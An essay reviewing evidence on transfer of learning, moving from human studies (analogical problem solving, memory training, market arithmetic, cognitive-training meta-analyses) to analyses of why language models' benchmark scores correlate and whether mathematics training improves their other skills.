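| Place | The same classroom | A market stall |
| Time | The same afternoon | Ten years later |
| Purpose | A school test | A household budget |
| Company | Working alone, as before | Negotiating with other people |
| Form | In writing | In conversation |

The other three dimensions concern what the pupil carries over. The first is whether it is a fixed procedure or a broad principle. The second is whether the benefit is speed, accuracy or a better approach. The third is whether the pupil only has to carry out a named method or must also realise, without prompting, that the method applies.

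Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked students how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. One answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only 8% of 50 students thought of this unaided.

Other students first memorised three stories, which they were told was a test of recall. In one story, a general wants to capture a fortress, but the roads to it have mines that will explode under a large force. He splits his army into small groups, which arrive by different roads at the same time. The students then tried the tumour problem, and some of them got a hint that one of the stories might help. Of the 12 who got the hint, 11 found the answer, compared with only 3 of the 15 who didn't. Two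 of those three gave incomplete answers and said they hadn't thought of using the stories. Both groups remembered the general's story equally well.

So people can carry an idea from warfare to medicine, which are far apart on the first dimension, but they often fail to notice that the idea is relevant. More of them noticed when they had read only the general's story. Without a hint, 43% solved the problem, and the total rose to 76% after they were given one. These were small experiments with a single problem, and the students carried over only one idea. Nothing in the results suggests that reading the story made anyone better at solving problems in general.

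### A memory for digits

In the late 1970s, William Chase and K. Anders Ericsson trained a student, SF, to repeat back random digits that he heard at a rate of one per second. He began with an ordinary span of 7 digits. *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* (Chase and Ericsson, 1979) reports that he reached 70 after 18 months and about 200 hours of training. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), which they wrote with Steve Faloon, reports a span of 79 after more than 230 hours.

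SF was a good long-distance runner, and he remembered groups of digits as running times. He stored 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. If a group made no sense as a time, he used an age or a date, so he remembered 893 as 89.3, the age of a very old man. He then arranged the groups into larger groups so that he could recall them in order.

When the researchers switched him from digits to letters, his span fell back to about six consonants, because running times didn't help him remember consonants. Comparing this with his 70 digits somewhat exaggerates the gap, since the single letter session took place after only three months of practice, when his digit span was still well below its later level. Chase and Ericsson conclude that his short-term memory never grew. Even at the end, he rarely grouped more than four digits together.

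The researchers taught SF's system to a second runner, and after about 75 hours he was ahead of where SF had been at the same stage. Years of running had made many times familiar to both men, which helped them learn to memorise digits. Running and memory tests look like distant fields, but knowledge transferred from one to the other through a shared element that probably nobody would have guessed beforehand.

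### Arithmetic in the market and at school

Two activities can also have less in common than they appear to. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (2025), Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi and 471 schoolchildren with no experience of selling.

Researchers posed as customers and bought awkward quantities from child vendors, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, paying with a 200-rupee note. The child had to work out that the potatoes cost 16 rupees and the onions 21, or 37 in total, and give 163 in change. In Kolkata, at least 95% of 201 children gave the right answer by their second try, mostly in their heads. Yet only 32% of the same children could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on a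 standard school test, although most had been at school when their class learned it.

The comparisons in Delhi came from several groups of children:

| Task | Working children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Written division on the school test | 15% | 56% |
| Spoken subtraction and division without a story, paper allowed | 45% | 59% |
| Imaginary purchases, paper allowed | 76% | 96% |
| Word problem about a shopping trip, no paper, first try | 36% | 1% |
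| Selling goods (a real market for the working children; a pretend one with a time limit and no paper for the schoolchildren) | 85% | 10% |

Banerjee and colleagues tested several other explanations. Rewards for correct answers made no clear difference to either group. Encouragement made the working children less stressed but no more accurate, and hints about how to simplify a problem didn't help. However, the children weren't randomly assigned to work or study, and the Delhi schoolchildren were on average a full grade ahead.

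The paper's title overstates its results. With paper and enough time, the schoolchildren solved 96% of the imaginary purchases, so they could apply their school arithmetic to shopping. Their methods were too slow to use in their heads, partly because many of them turned a multiplication into a long addition. The working children did only modestly worse on spoken additions and multiplications without any story (64% correct) than on questions about something concrete (72%).

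Much of the difference seems to be between quick mental calculation and slow written calculation, which use different methods even though we call both arithmetic. The working children broke 11 × 43 into 10 × 43 plus 43, while the schoolchildren tended to use procedures from class that they had only half mastered. Working children who still went to school did almost twice as well on abstract sums as those who had left, but no better on the shopping problem. If school arithmetic doesn't reliably improve market arithmetic, we should be cautious about expecting chess to improve either.

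### Courses meant to raise general ability

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, according to *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017). (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and equals 15 points on most IQ tests.) People have therefore hoped that chess lessons would make children smarter. Others have hoped for similar benefits from music lessons, video games, or exercises for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

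Trials usually report the effect of such a course as a standardised difference, $g$, which here has nothing to do with general intelligence. Leaving out a small correction for sample size, it is

$$g = \frac{(\text{trained group's gain}) - (\text{control group's gain})}{\text{standard deviation before training}}$$

If the trained group's average IQ rises from 100 to 106 and the control group's from 100 to 104, then $g$ is 2/15, or 0.13. Without the control group, the course's effect would seem three times as large. As with Thorndike and Woodworth's eight untrained people, most of the gain comes from taking the test again.

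A study with a passive control group, which does nothing, can overstate the effect of training. Children in a new and exciting course may try harder on the final test, and their teachers may expect more of them. An active control group does something else that is equally engaging, so it gets the same boost. In Sala and Gobet's analysis, the average effect of music lessons on other skills was 0.25 against passive control groups and only 0.03 against active ones. For working-memory training, the figures were 0.18 and 0.05.

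An active control group could hide a real benefit if its activity also improved the skill being tested. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) avoided this problem by comparing chess lessons with both draughts lessons and normal classes alone. The study involved 233 Italian children, and the chess and draughts groups each had 25 hours of lessons. Afterwards, the adjusted average scores on six mathematics problems were 1.64 for the chess group, 1.75 for the draughts group and 1.83 for the children who had only normal classes. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. The paper also describes a much larger British trial, in which almost 2,000 pupils learned chess for a year and did no better in public examinations a year later than a similar number who had not.

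Publication bias is another reason to distrust early results. Researchers and journals prefer positive findings, so trials that find nothing often stay unpublished. This distorts the results of small trials most. In a simple comparison with 20 people per group, which is typical for this field, an effect has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. With 175 people per group, it needs to reach only about 0.21. If a course does nothing and journals publish only results that are significant by chance, the published effects will be larger in small trials than in large ones.

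Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), correct for this partly by fitting a line through the results:

$$g_j = b_0 + b_1\,SE_j + e_j$$

Here $g_j$ is the effect in trial $j$, $SE_j$ is its standard error (its imprecision, which is larger for smaller trials), and $e_j$ is the difference between the trial's effect and the line. The intercept $b_0$ estimates the effect in a perfectly precise trial. In the example, the standard errors are about 0.32 and 0.11, and the line through the two points has an intercept very close to zero. So the method would correctly estimate that the course has no effect.

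Sala and colleagues combined separate meta-analyses covering 332 samples and almost 22,000 people. Working-memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks. The average effect was 0.30, or 0.19 after correcting for publication bias and using only active control groups. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, set out the results for far transfer, such as from memory exercises to reasoning or from music to mathematics:

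| Training | All trials, uncorrected | Active controls only, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory, typically developing children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Working memory, adults | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Action video games, adults | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Other video games, adults | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Music, children | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Chess, children | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Games with physical exercise, older adults | 0.15 | −0.02 |

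Gobet and Sala conclude that "Far-transfer effects do not exist." The corrected average effect across all the programmes is zero, and they find that the differences between programmes are no larger than chance would produce, so there is no reason to think that one works and another doesn't.

However, these near-zero estimates are suspiciously close together. By Sala and colleagues' own figures, sampling error alone should give them a standard deviation of about 0.055, but it is about 0.012. One likely reason is a rule in their methods. If the line gave no evidence of a real effect, they chose whichever of several corrected estimates was closest to zero. The true average could therefore be slightly above zero, but probably not by much, since even the uncorrected figure of 0.12 would only move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

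There is also a dispute about music. *Near and far transfer* reanalyzes data from a later meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet, and argues that they left out near-transfer results for the children who learned music but kept them for the active control groups. A control group that had language lessons, for example, would have an unfair advantage on a language test. With this corrected, the average effect of music was 0.234 and statistically significant. The complaint is reasonable, and music may well be an exception. However, the new figure still depends on how one sorts outcomes into near and far transfer, and even if it is right, the benefit would be modest.

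Barnett and Ceci think it is misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. Gobet and Sala can answer that they looked for variation between programmes and found none. But these programmes are fairly similar on several of the nine dimensions. Most are short courses, with tests straight afterwards. The meta-analyses give good evidence that such courses don't raise general ability, but much weaker evidence about what ten years of education might do.

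### Does school raise a general capacity?

School lasts far longer than any of these courses and covers many more subjects, and it does seem to raise intelligence scores. In a 2018 meta-analysis of studies covering more than 600,000 people, the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that each extra year of education adds roughly one to five IQ points (about 0.07 to 0.33 standard deviations).

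Clever children tend to stay at school longer, so simply comparing people with more and less schooling would exaggerate the benefit. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob used studies that tried to correct for this. Some took account of people's scores from before the extra schooling. Others looked at changes in the law that kept a whole generation at school for longer, or compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. The estimates differ between methods, but all of them show a benefit.

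This is the best evidence that training can raise a general capacity in people, but higher scores on an intelligence test could also come from improvements in many separate skills. Pupils learn words, practise arithmetic, and get used to answering odd questions under time limits, all of which help on the tests. In the notation used earlier, schooling might raise $g$ or many of the $k$ terms.

If schooling raises shared capacity by an amount $\Delta$, the gain on test $d$ is $\lambda_d \Delta$, so a test with a loading of 0.8 should gain twice as much as one with a loading of 0.4. If schooling teaches separate skills, the gains should depend on what the school teaches. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary checked this in 2015 with about a thousand Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and a range of tests at about 70. The model that fitted the scores best was one in which education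 improved particular abilities directly, rather than through the general factor. This favours many skills over one capacity, though the evidence comes from only one group of people, long after they had left school.

A recent trial shows how a broad skill can look like a general capacity. Gilbert and Kim (2026), in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, analysed a reading programme in 30 American primary schools. Researchers randomly assigned each school to teach the programme for three years or one. More than a year after it ended, pupils who had taken the three-year version were 0.14 standard deviations ahead of the one-year group in mathematics, although the programme had taught them no mathematics.

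About half of this benefit seems to have come through better reading. The state's mathematics test consists mostly of word problems, and the released questions include no plain sums, so a child who reads badly will struggle even if their arithmetic is good. Reading is an element that most school subjects share. The rest is unexplained, and the split is uncertain because something else, such as general intelligence, could affect both reading and later mathematics. Still, three years of reading lessons helped children in another subject, unlike 25 hours of chess.

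### Carrying over a skill and learning a new one

These results count against claim C, that training in a few domains raises a shared capacity and so improves performance in others. There is fairly strong evidence that a few dozen hours of demanding practice don't do this for adults, and that short courses don't do it for children, though years of schooling may have some general effect. The results are only indirect evidence about AI, partly because an adult brain may respond less to practice than a language model does to training.

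Claim B remains open, because a single capacity could cause the correlations between people's scores even if practice doesn't improve it. Sala and Gobet think that chess players score highly because people with more cognitive ability are more likely to take up chess and do well at it. The ensemble hypothesis predicts the same failures of transfer, so we can't use them to decide which of the two is right.

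The trials also don't measure whether training in one field helps people learn another faster, which matters to the core hypothesis. Suppose two groups take up Go, and one has already spent a year on chess. On the first day, both groups score 10 out of 100. After 50 hours of practice, the chess players score 40 and the others 30. A researcher who tested them only on the first day would report no transfer, even though their earlier training had helped the chess players learn Go faster. In their first report, Thorndike and Woodworth acknowledged that their own experiments had measured ability after training, not the ability to improve.

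SF's case has the same gap, because one session was too short to show how quickly he could learn letters. His system of groups within groups should work for letters too, once he had found a way to make groups of letters memorable. He might then have reached a span of 20 letters much sooner than a beginner. The second runner did learn faster, thanks to knowledge he already had. This fits the ensemble hypothesis, because the benefit came from a particular overlap between running and digits.

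Some educators care more about this kind of benefit than about immediate transfer. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes school superintendents who wanted their pupils to be able to "learn for themselves" after leaving. To test whether training in one field helps people learn an unrelated one, researchers would have to teach the second field to people with and without that training and compare their progress over weeks or months.

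The existing trials hint that memory exercises and video games do not make people generally quicker to learn. Many of the trials tested far transfer with reasoning puzzles, which measure how well people cope with unfamiliar problems. If the training had made people quicker to learn, we might expect their puzzle scores to rise at least a little, but after correction they hardly rose at all. However, each puzzle takes only a minute or two, while learning a new field takes months, so the training could have helped people learn a new field without helping them solve the puzzles.

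## Why AI models' benchmark scores correlate

Language models' scores in different subjects correlate, as those of Spearman's schoolboys did, but more strongly. On benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, a model that beats another at programming usually beats it at mathematics, law and biology too. So claim A holds for AI as well as for people, and the dispute is again about claim B, that one capacity causes the correlation.

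Thomson's many overlapping influences could produce the correlation in AI models too. But unlike boys in one school, some models are years newer than others, and newer models are better at nearly everything.

### One factor or several?

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 early models on 27 tasks. Scores on different tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, and three factors described them best: reasoning, comprehension, and skill at predicting the next word. These factors accounted for 82% of the variance and correlated only moderately with each other (0.22 to 0.51). Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting the next word (−0.50), so the abilities didn't all improve together. However, 29 models are very few for 27 tasks,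 and even the three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly.

A much larger analysis soon supported a single factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) took scores from a website where people share models, removed near-copies, and kept 591 models with scores on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people, and a general factor explained 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac had expected four groups of abilities beneath the general factor but found only one, which combined knowledge with reading.

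Ilić and Gignac suggest that the correlations are higher in models than in people partly because the tests were long and models don't get tired, which reduced random error. The tests were also less varied than a good set of tests for people. None measured spatial ability, and three tests of knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or more. They also leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or accumulated knowledge.

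The models in both studies are far out of date, but newer ones give similar results. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one factor that explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports one factor that explained almost 70%, and perhaps two smaller ones. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, but in each case one factor is far larger than any other.

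Krakauer argues that the general factor has been weakening. He split the models by release date and looked at their scores on the same four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming:

| Models released | Number of models | Average correlation | Share of variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
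| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall to 64% coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. This could be because developers had begun to improve reasoning separately from knowledge. But the figure is based on only four models, and with so few, the first component would typically explain more than half the variance even if the four tests were completely unrelated. When Krakauer added the models one by one in order of release, without dropping older ones, the share peaked at 95.5% and then fell only to 93.3%.

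He also removed the general factor from the scores on five tests and found that seven of the ten correlations between them became negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialised abilities beneath the general one, but most of the effect is an arithmetic result of removing the factor. If five tests contribute about equally to a factor, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, which forces an average correlation of about −0.25. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative, including those between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and programming (0.53).

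### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So models that rank high on a coding benchmark, for example, also tend to rank high on a mathematics benchmark.

Because the rankings agree so well, Epoch AI combines the benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They assume that model $m$'s score on benchmark $b$ is

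$$\text{score}_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores on it rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If $\alpha_b$ is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 12%.

A computer then finds the values that best fit the known scores. This works even though most models have been run on only a few of the benchmarks. If one model has been run on benchmarks 1 and 2, and another on benchmarks 2 and 3, their scores on benchmark 2 put all three benchmarks on the same scale. Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible total.

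A single index can't fully describe a model, but on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for an average of 81% of the variance. The exceptions form a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the opposite.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for such patterns using principal component analysis. The first component explained about half the variance and had a positive weight on every benchmark listed. The second was barely larger than random data would produce. It had positive weights on benchmarks where a model acts for itself, for example by operating a computer or building a factory in a video game, and negative weights on video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics problems. Burnham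 named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. A high score means that a model was worse at mathematics than its overall ability would suggest, but not necessarily bad at it.

### "Deep" and "contingent" worlds

Burnham describes two worlds in which a single dimension would dominate the scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities that developers have to improve separately. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all of these abilities.

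DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. When developers began training language models on large amounts of ordinary web text, however, the models overtook specialised programs at one language task after another.

Burnham treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and on tasks where a model acts on its own, and its 2024 and 2025 models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks the large sums developers spend on training material for particular industries are stronger evidence. Developers would have less reason to spend this money if general ability were enough, although the material might also help in other fields.

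The strict version of the deep world, in which a developer can only raise all of a model's abilities at once, seems to be false. But size and pretraining might still raise all of a model's scores, even if later training in mathematics raised only its mathematics scores. Most of the variation in scores between models would then have a common cause, as in the deep world, but a model's superhuman mathematics would be only weak evidence of its other abilities.

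In the contingent world, developers could still produce very capable models by training them on almost everything. Burnham sees no limit to this in principle, but every improvement would cost money, and progress would continue only as long as the investment did.

### Holding release date fixed

Suppose that a developer has separate teams for law and mathematics, and that both make steady progress. Scores in each subject correlate with release date at 0.8 and are otherwise unrelated. Across models from several years, law and mathematics will then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, although the models have no shared ability. To find the correlation with date held fixed, we calculate

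$$r_{LM \cdot D} = \frac{r_{LM} - r_{LD}\, r_{MD}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{LD}^2)(1 - r_{MD}^2)}} = \frac{0.64 - 0.64}{0.36} = 0$$

where $L$ is the law score, $M$ the mathematics score and $D$ the release date. So among models released in the same month, the ones that are better at law are no better at mathematics.

If law and mathematics had correlated at 0.9 instead, date would still account for 0.64 of that, but the correlation with date held fixed would be (0.9 − 0.64)/0.36, or 0.72. Real scores look more like this second case. For each of five tests, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below it. Date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance on each test. The remaining differences still correlated at 0.71 on average, and the first component's share of the variance fell only from 90% to 77%. The analysis covered only 19 models.

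Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran a similar test on newer models, using 12 benchmarks from a leaderboard in July 2026. Only 96 entries had all 12 scores, and some were the same model with different reasoning settings. Release date explained about half the variance in the main factor. When Zhu removed the effect of date, that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. When each model was counted only once, the fall was 24 points. But even after the adjustment for date, only one factor was larger than random data would produce.

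Release date therefore explains a good part of the correlation but not all of it. Models released at the same time still differ in something that affects most of their scores.

That something could be size or money. A company may release a large model and a small one on the same day, and the large one will usually do better on every test. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, concludes that the dominant factor in an older set of scores was largely a proxy for size. Zhu reports that removing the effect of size from those scores lowered their average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. Budgets could also make scores correlate without any common ability, if richer developers spend more on every domain.

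Adjusting for date or size can also remove too much. If there is a shared ability and developers have been raising it year after year, much of the difference between old and new models is in that ability, and adjusting for date removes it. Size is even harder to handle because it may be a common cause itself. If bigger networks are better at everything, claim B is true in a sense. But training a model on proofs doesn't make it bigger, so an effect of size wouldn't support claim C, that training in a few domains improves performance in others.

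### Other reasons for scores to rise together

Most language models learn from much the same internet text, but some developers collect more of it or remove more of the low-quality text. Their models know more about every subject the text covers, so they score higher in both history and chemistry, even if nothing they learned about history helps with chemistry.

Benchmarks also have more in common than their names suggest. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated how much of various abilities the questions in 20 benchmarks require. A civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required a lot of most other abilities on their list. Scores on two such tests would correlate because the tests require many of the same abilities, much as in Kovacs and Conway's theory of human scores. But very few questions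 required much understanding of other people's minds. If benchmark developers mostly choose written questions with easily checked answers, the correlations may not extend to other kinds of work.

Developers also know in advance which tests people will use to judge their models. Krakauer points out that they train with these benchmarks in mind, and that benchmark designers build new tests around what models can already do. If developers prepare their models for all the well-known tests, scores will rise together even if the skills tested are unrelated.

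### Predicting scores on new tasks

We can use the correlations to predict a model's missing scores from its known ones without knowing why the scores correlate. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests a method for doing this on 27 newly released models, using only data from before each model's release. With five known scores per model, the typical error was 4.83 points.

Zhu predicted models' scores on four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work. A model's average score on the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance, and using three factors instead of the average explained 81%. This small gain disappeared with some prediction methods. Release date and measures of scale alone explained 46%. So an overall score is a good guide to a model's result on a professional benchmark, but a fair part of what it captures is how new the model is.

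These methods predict a model's total score on a benchmark, whereas ADeLe, a system from Zhou and colleagues, predicts whether a model will succeed on an individual question. ADeLe has 18 scales, which cover reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, attention, understanding of other minds, and how unusual the question is. A language model rates each question on every scale, following written instructions. Ratings start at 0, and the greatest demands are rated 5 or more. The researchers then give the rated questions to the model they want to assess. That model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

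In a simplified case with four scales, a model's abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. Comparing averages would hide this, because the model's average ability is well above the question's average demand. In practice, a separate program learns to predict the model's success from a question's demands, using the model's earlier successes and failures.

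Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 models and more than 16,000 questions. They measured how often the program predicts a higher chance of success on a question the model got right than on one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect predictions would score 1.

| Questions to predict | ADeLe's result |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from tasks the program had not seen | 0.81 |
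| Questions from benchmarks the program had not seen | 0.75 |

The researchers also trained a language model to make the same predictions from the text of the questions. It did as well as ADeLe on familiar tasks, but it scored 0.79 on unseen tasks and fell much further behind ADeLe on unseen benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe* gives an accuracy of about 88% for predictions about two of the models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. Zhou and colleagues report very similar scores for these models on familiar tasks, 0.88 and 0.87, so the 88% may not be the share of correct predictions about unfamiliar tasks.

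The largest decline, to 0.75, was for reasoning models, the kind that matters most now. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make those models fail. ADeLe is still clearly better than guessing on an unseen benchmark, but far from reliable.

The ability profiles also show that models differ in their particular strengths as well as in overall ability. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models were better at mathematics and logic, but also at picking out relevant information and answering questions about other people's thoughts. Training in reasoning may therefore help beyond mathematics and programming. However, only about 300 questions tested understanding of other minds, and the models differed in many ways besides their training in reasoning.

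ADeLe's success doesn't show how many abilities there are. Hard questions tend to be hard for every model, so difficulty ratings would be useful in the deep world too. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their ratings predicted success about as well as the full set. Someone who knew only that a model was superhuman at mathematics would be unable to fill in most of its ADeLe profile.

### What could tell the two worlds apart

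Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual that they haven't met in training, and checking whether their scores correlate with general capability. The scores should correlate in the deep world but not in the contingent world, because no developer has paid for that ability. However, outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make exceptions to the general pattern seem more common than they are.

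Haznitrama and colleagues ran something fairly close to such a test. They adapted three tasks that psychologists use to study brain function. The first is a set of pattern puzzles. In the second, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens without needlessly reopening any. In the third, the player sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the average score on these tasks correlated at 0.86 with the average on 11 standard benchmarks.

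Developers probably hadn't put much effort into card sorting, so this favours the deep world. But with only ten models, the true correlation could easily be as low as 0.5, and the study did not hold release date fixed. However, when the pattern puzzles came as images, scores on them hardly correlated with the standard benchmarks (0.09). The models sometimes described shapes that weren't in the picture, so they may have misread the puzzles, whatever their reasoning ability.

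A low score on an unusual test can also come from the software around the model, as it partly did with the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. So a convincing test would compare many models of similar size from the same few months, using the same software and tasks that their developers had no reason to prepare for. The test would be stronger if the developers had concentrated on different domains, because in the deep world the models' scores would still be closely correlated.

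Correlations between benchmark scores only compare finished models, and developers change many things at once between one model and the next. If a new model is better at both proofs and contract law, we can't tell from its scores whether training on proofs made it better at contract law. To find out, someone has to train one model on proofs alone and test it on contract law before and after.

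## What training a model in one domain does to its performance in others

Researchers can run the headmaster's experiment more cleanly on a language model than he could on his pupils. They copy a model, train one copy only on mathematics problems, and give both copies the same tests in programming, law or biology. The copies were identical before the training, so any difference in their scores too large to be chance must come from the training. This tests claim C directly, which correlations between finished models can't do. A test is in-domain if it resembles what the model trained on, and out-of-domain if it doesn't.

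Pretraining is the best historical example of one training task producing broad gains. Models trained to predict the next word overtook many systems built specifically for translation, summarisation and other language tasks, often with only a little extra training. But the training text covered nearly every subject, so pretraining shows broad practice producing broad skill, while claim C requires narrow practice to produce it.

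These experiments can mislead in much the same way as retesting people. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that a model trained to find counterexamples improved from 13% to 65% on a standard set of mathematics problems. The original model scored badly largely because it didn't put its answers in the format the marking program expected. A first stage of training, in which the model imitated examples and picked up that format, raised its score to 55%. Reinforcement learning added the other 10 points.

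### Imitating solutions or finding them

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models trained to reason. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved at other things. To find out why, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, on about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions, and a program rewarded correct answers.

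| Test | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
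| Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both methods greatly improved the model's mathematics, but only reinforcement learning improved every other score in the table. To put a number on this, Huan and colleagues define a transferability index. For each group $g$ of tests, they average the relative gains and divide by the same average for mathematics:

$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b \in B_g} \frac{R_b^{\text{after}} - R_b^{\text{before}}}{R_b^{\text{before}}}, \qquad \text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

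Here $B_g$ is the set of tests in the group and $R_b$ is the score on test $b$. An index of 100 means that scores in the group rose as much, in relative terms, as scores in mathematics. With reinforcement learning, the index was 79.6 for other reasoning tests and 29.3 for tests that need little reasoning. With supervised fine-tuning, it was 68.6 for the first group and −41.2 for the second.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because relative gains give great weight to any test on which the model started with a low score. The relative gain was 511% on planning and between 7% and 37% on the other three reasoning tests. The first index would be about 15 without the planning test, and the second would be about 5 without CoQA. The starting score for planning is also doubtful, since *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 54.3 for the same model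 on the same test.

The losses from supervised fine-tuning may be exaggerated too. HaluEval asks yes-or-no questions, so random answers would be right about half the time. A score of 2.3 suggests that the model had stopped giving answers the marking program could read, so it doesn't show that the model could no longer recognise false statements.

Still, supervised fine-tuning changed the model more than reinforcement learning did. When the model wrote a resignation email, reinforcement learning had changed the ranking of likely next words at only 14 points in its answer, while supervised fine-tuning had changed it at 158. Many of the words affected by fine-tuning were typical of working through a maths problem, such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively".

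Huan and colleagues first attributed the difference to reinforcement learning itself. In the 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, they conclude that it depends on whether the training is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from responses it produced itself. On-policy training transferred better even when it was supervised. This makes sense, because training a model on its own answers should do less to change how it handles unrelated tasks, such as writing emails. But keeping old abilities is a weaker result than gaining new ones. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning on mathematics does less damage elsewhere, but that its gains outside mathematics are limited.

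Training by imitation can also improve performance in other domains if it goes on long enough. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained the same Qwen model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, its scores outside mathematics had hardly improved, and some had fallen. After eight passes, several of those scores had recovered to well above where they started.

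They also varied what the model imitated. In one version of the data, they left out the thinking and kept only a summary of each solution. In another, they replaced the mathematics problems with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

| Training data | Competition mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
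| None (original model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with full thinking | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, summaries only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
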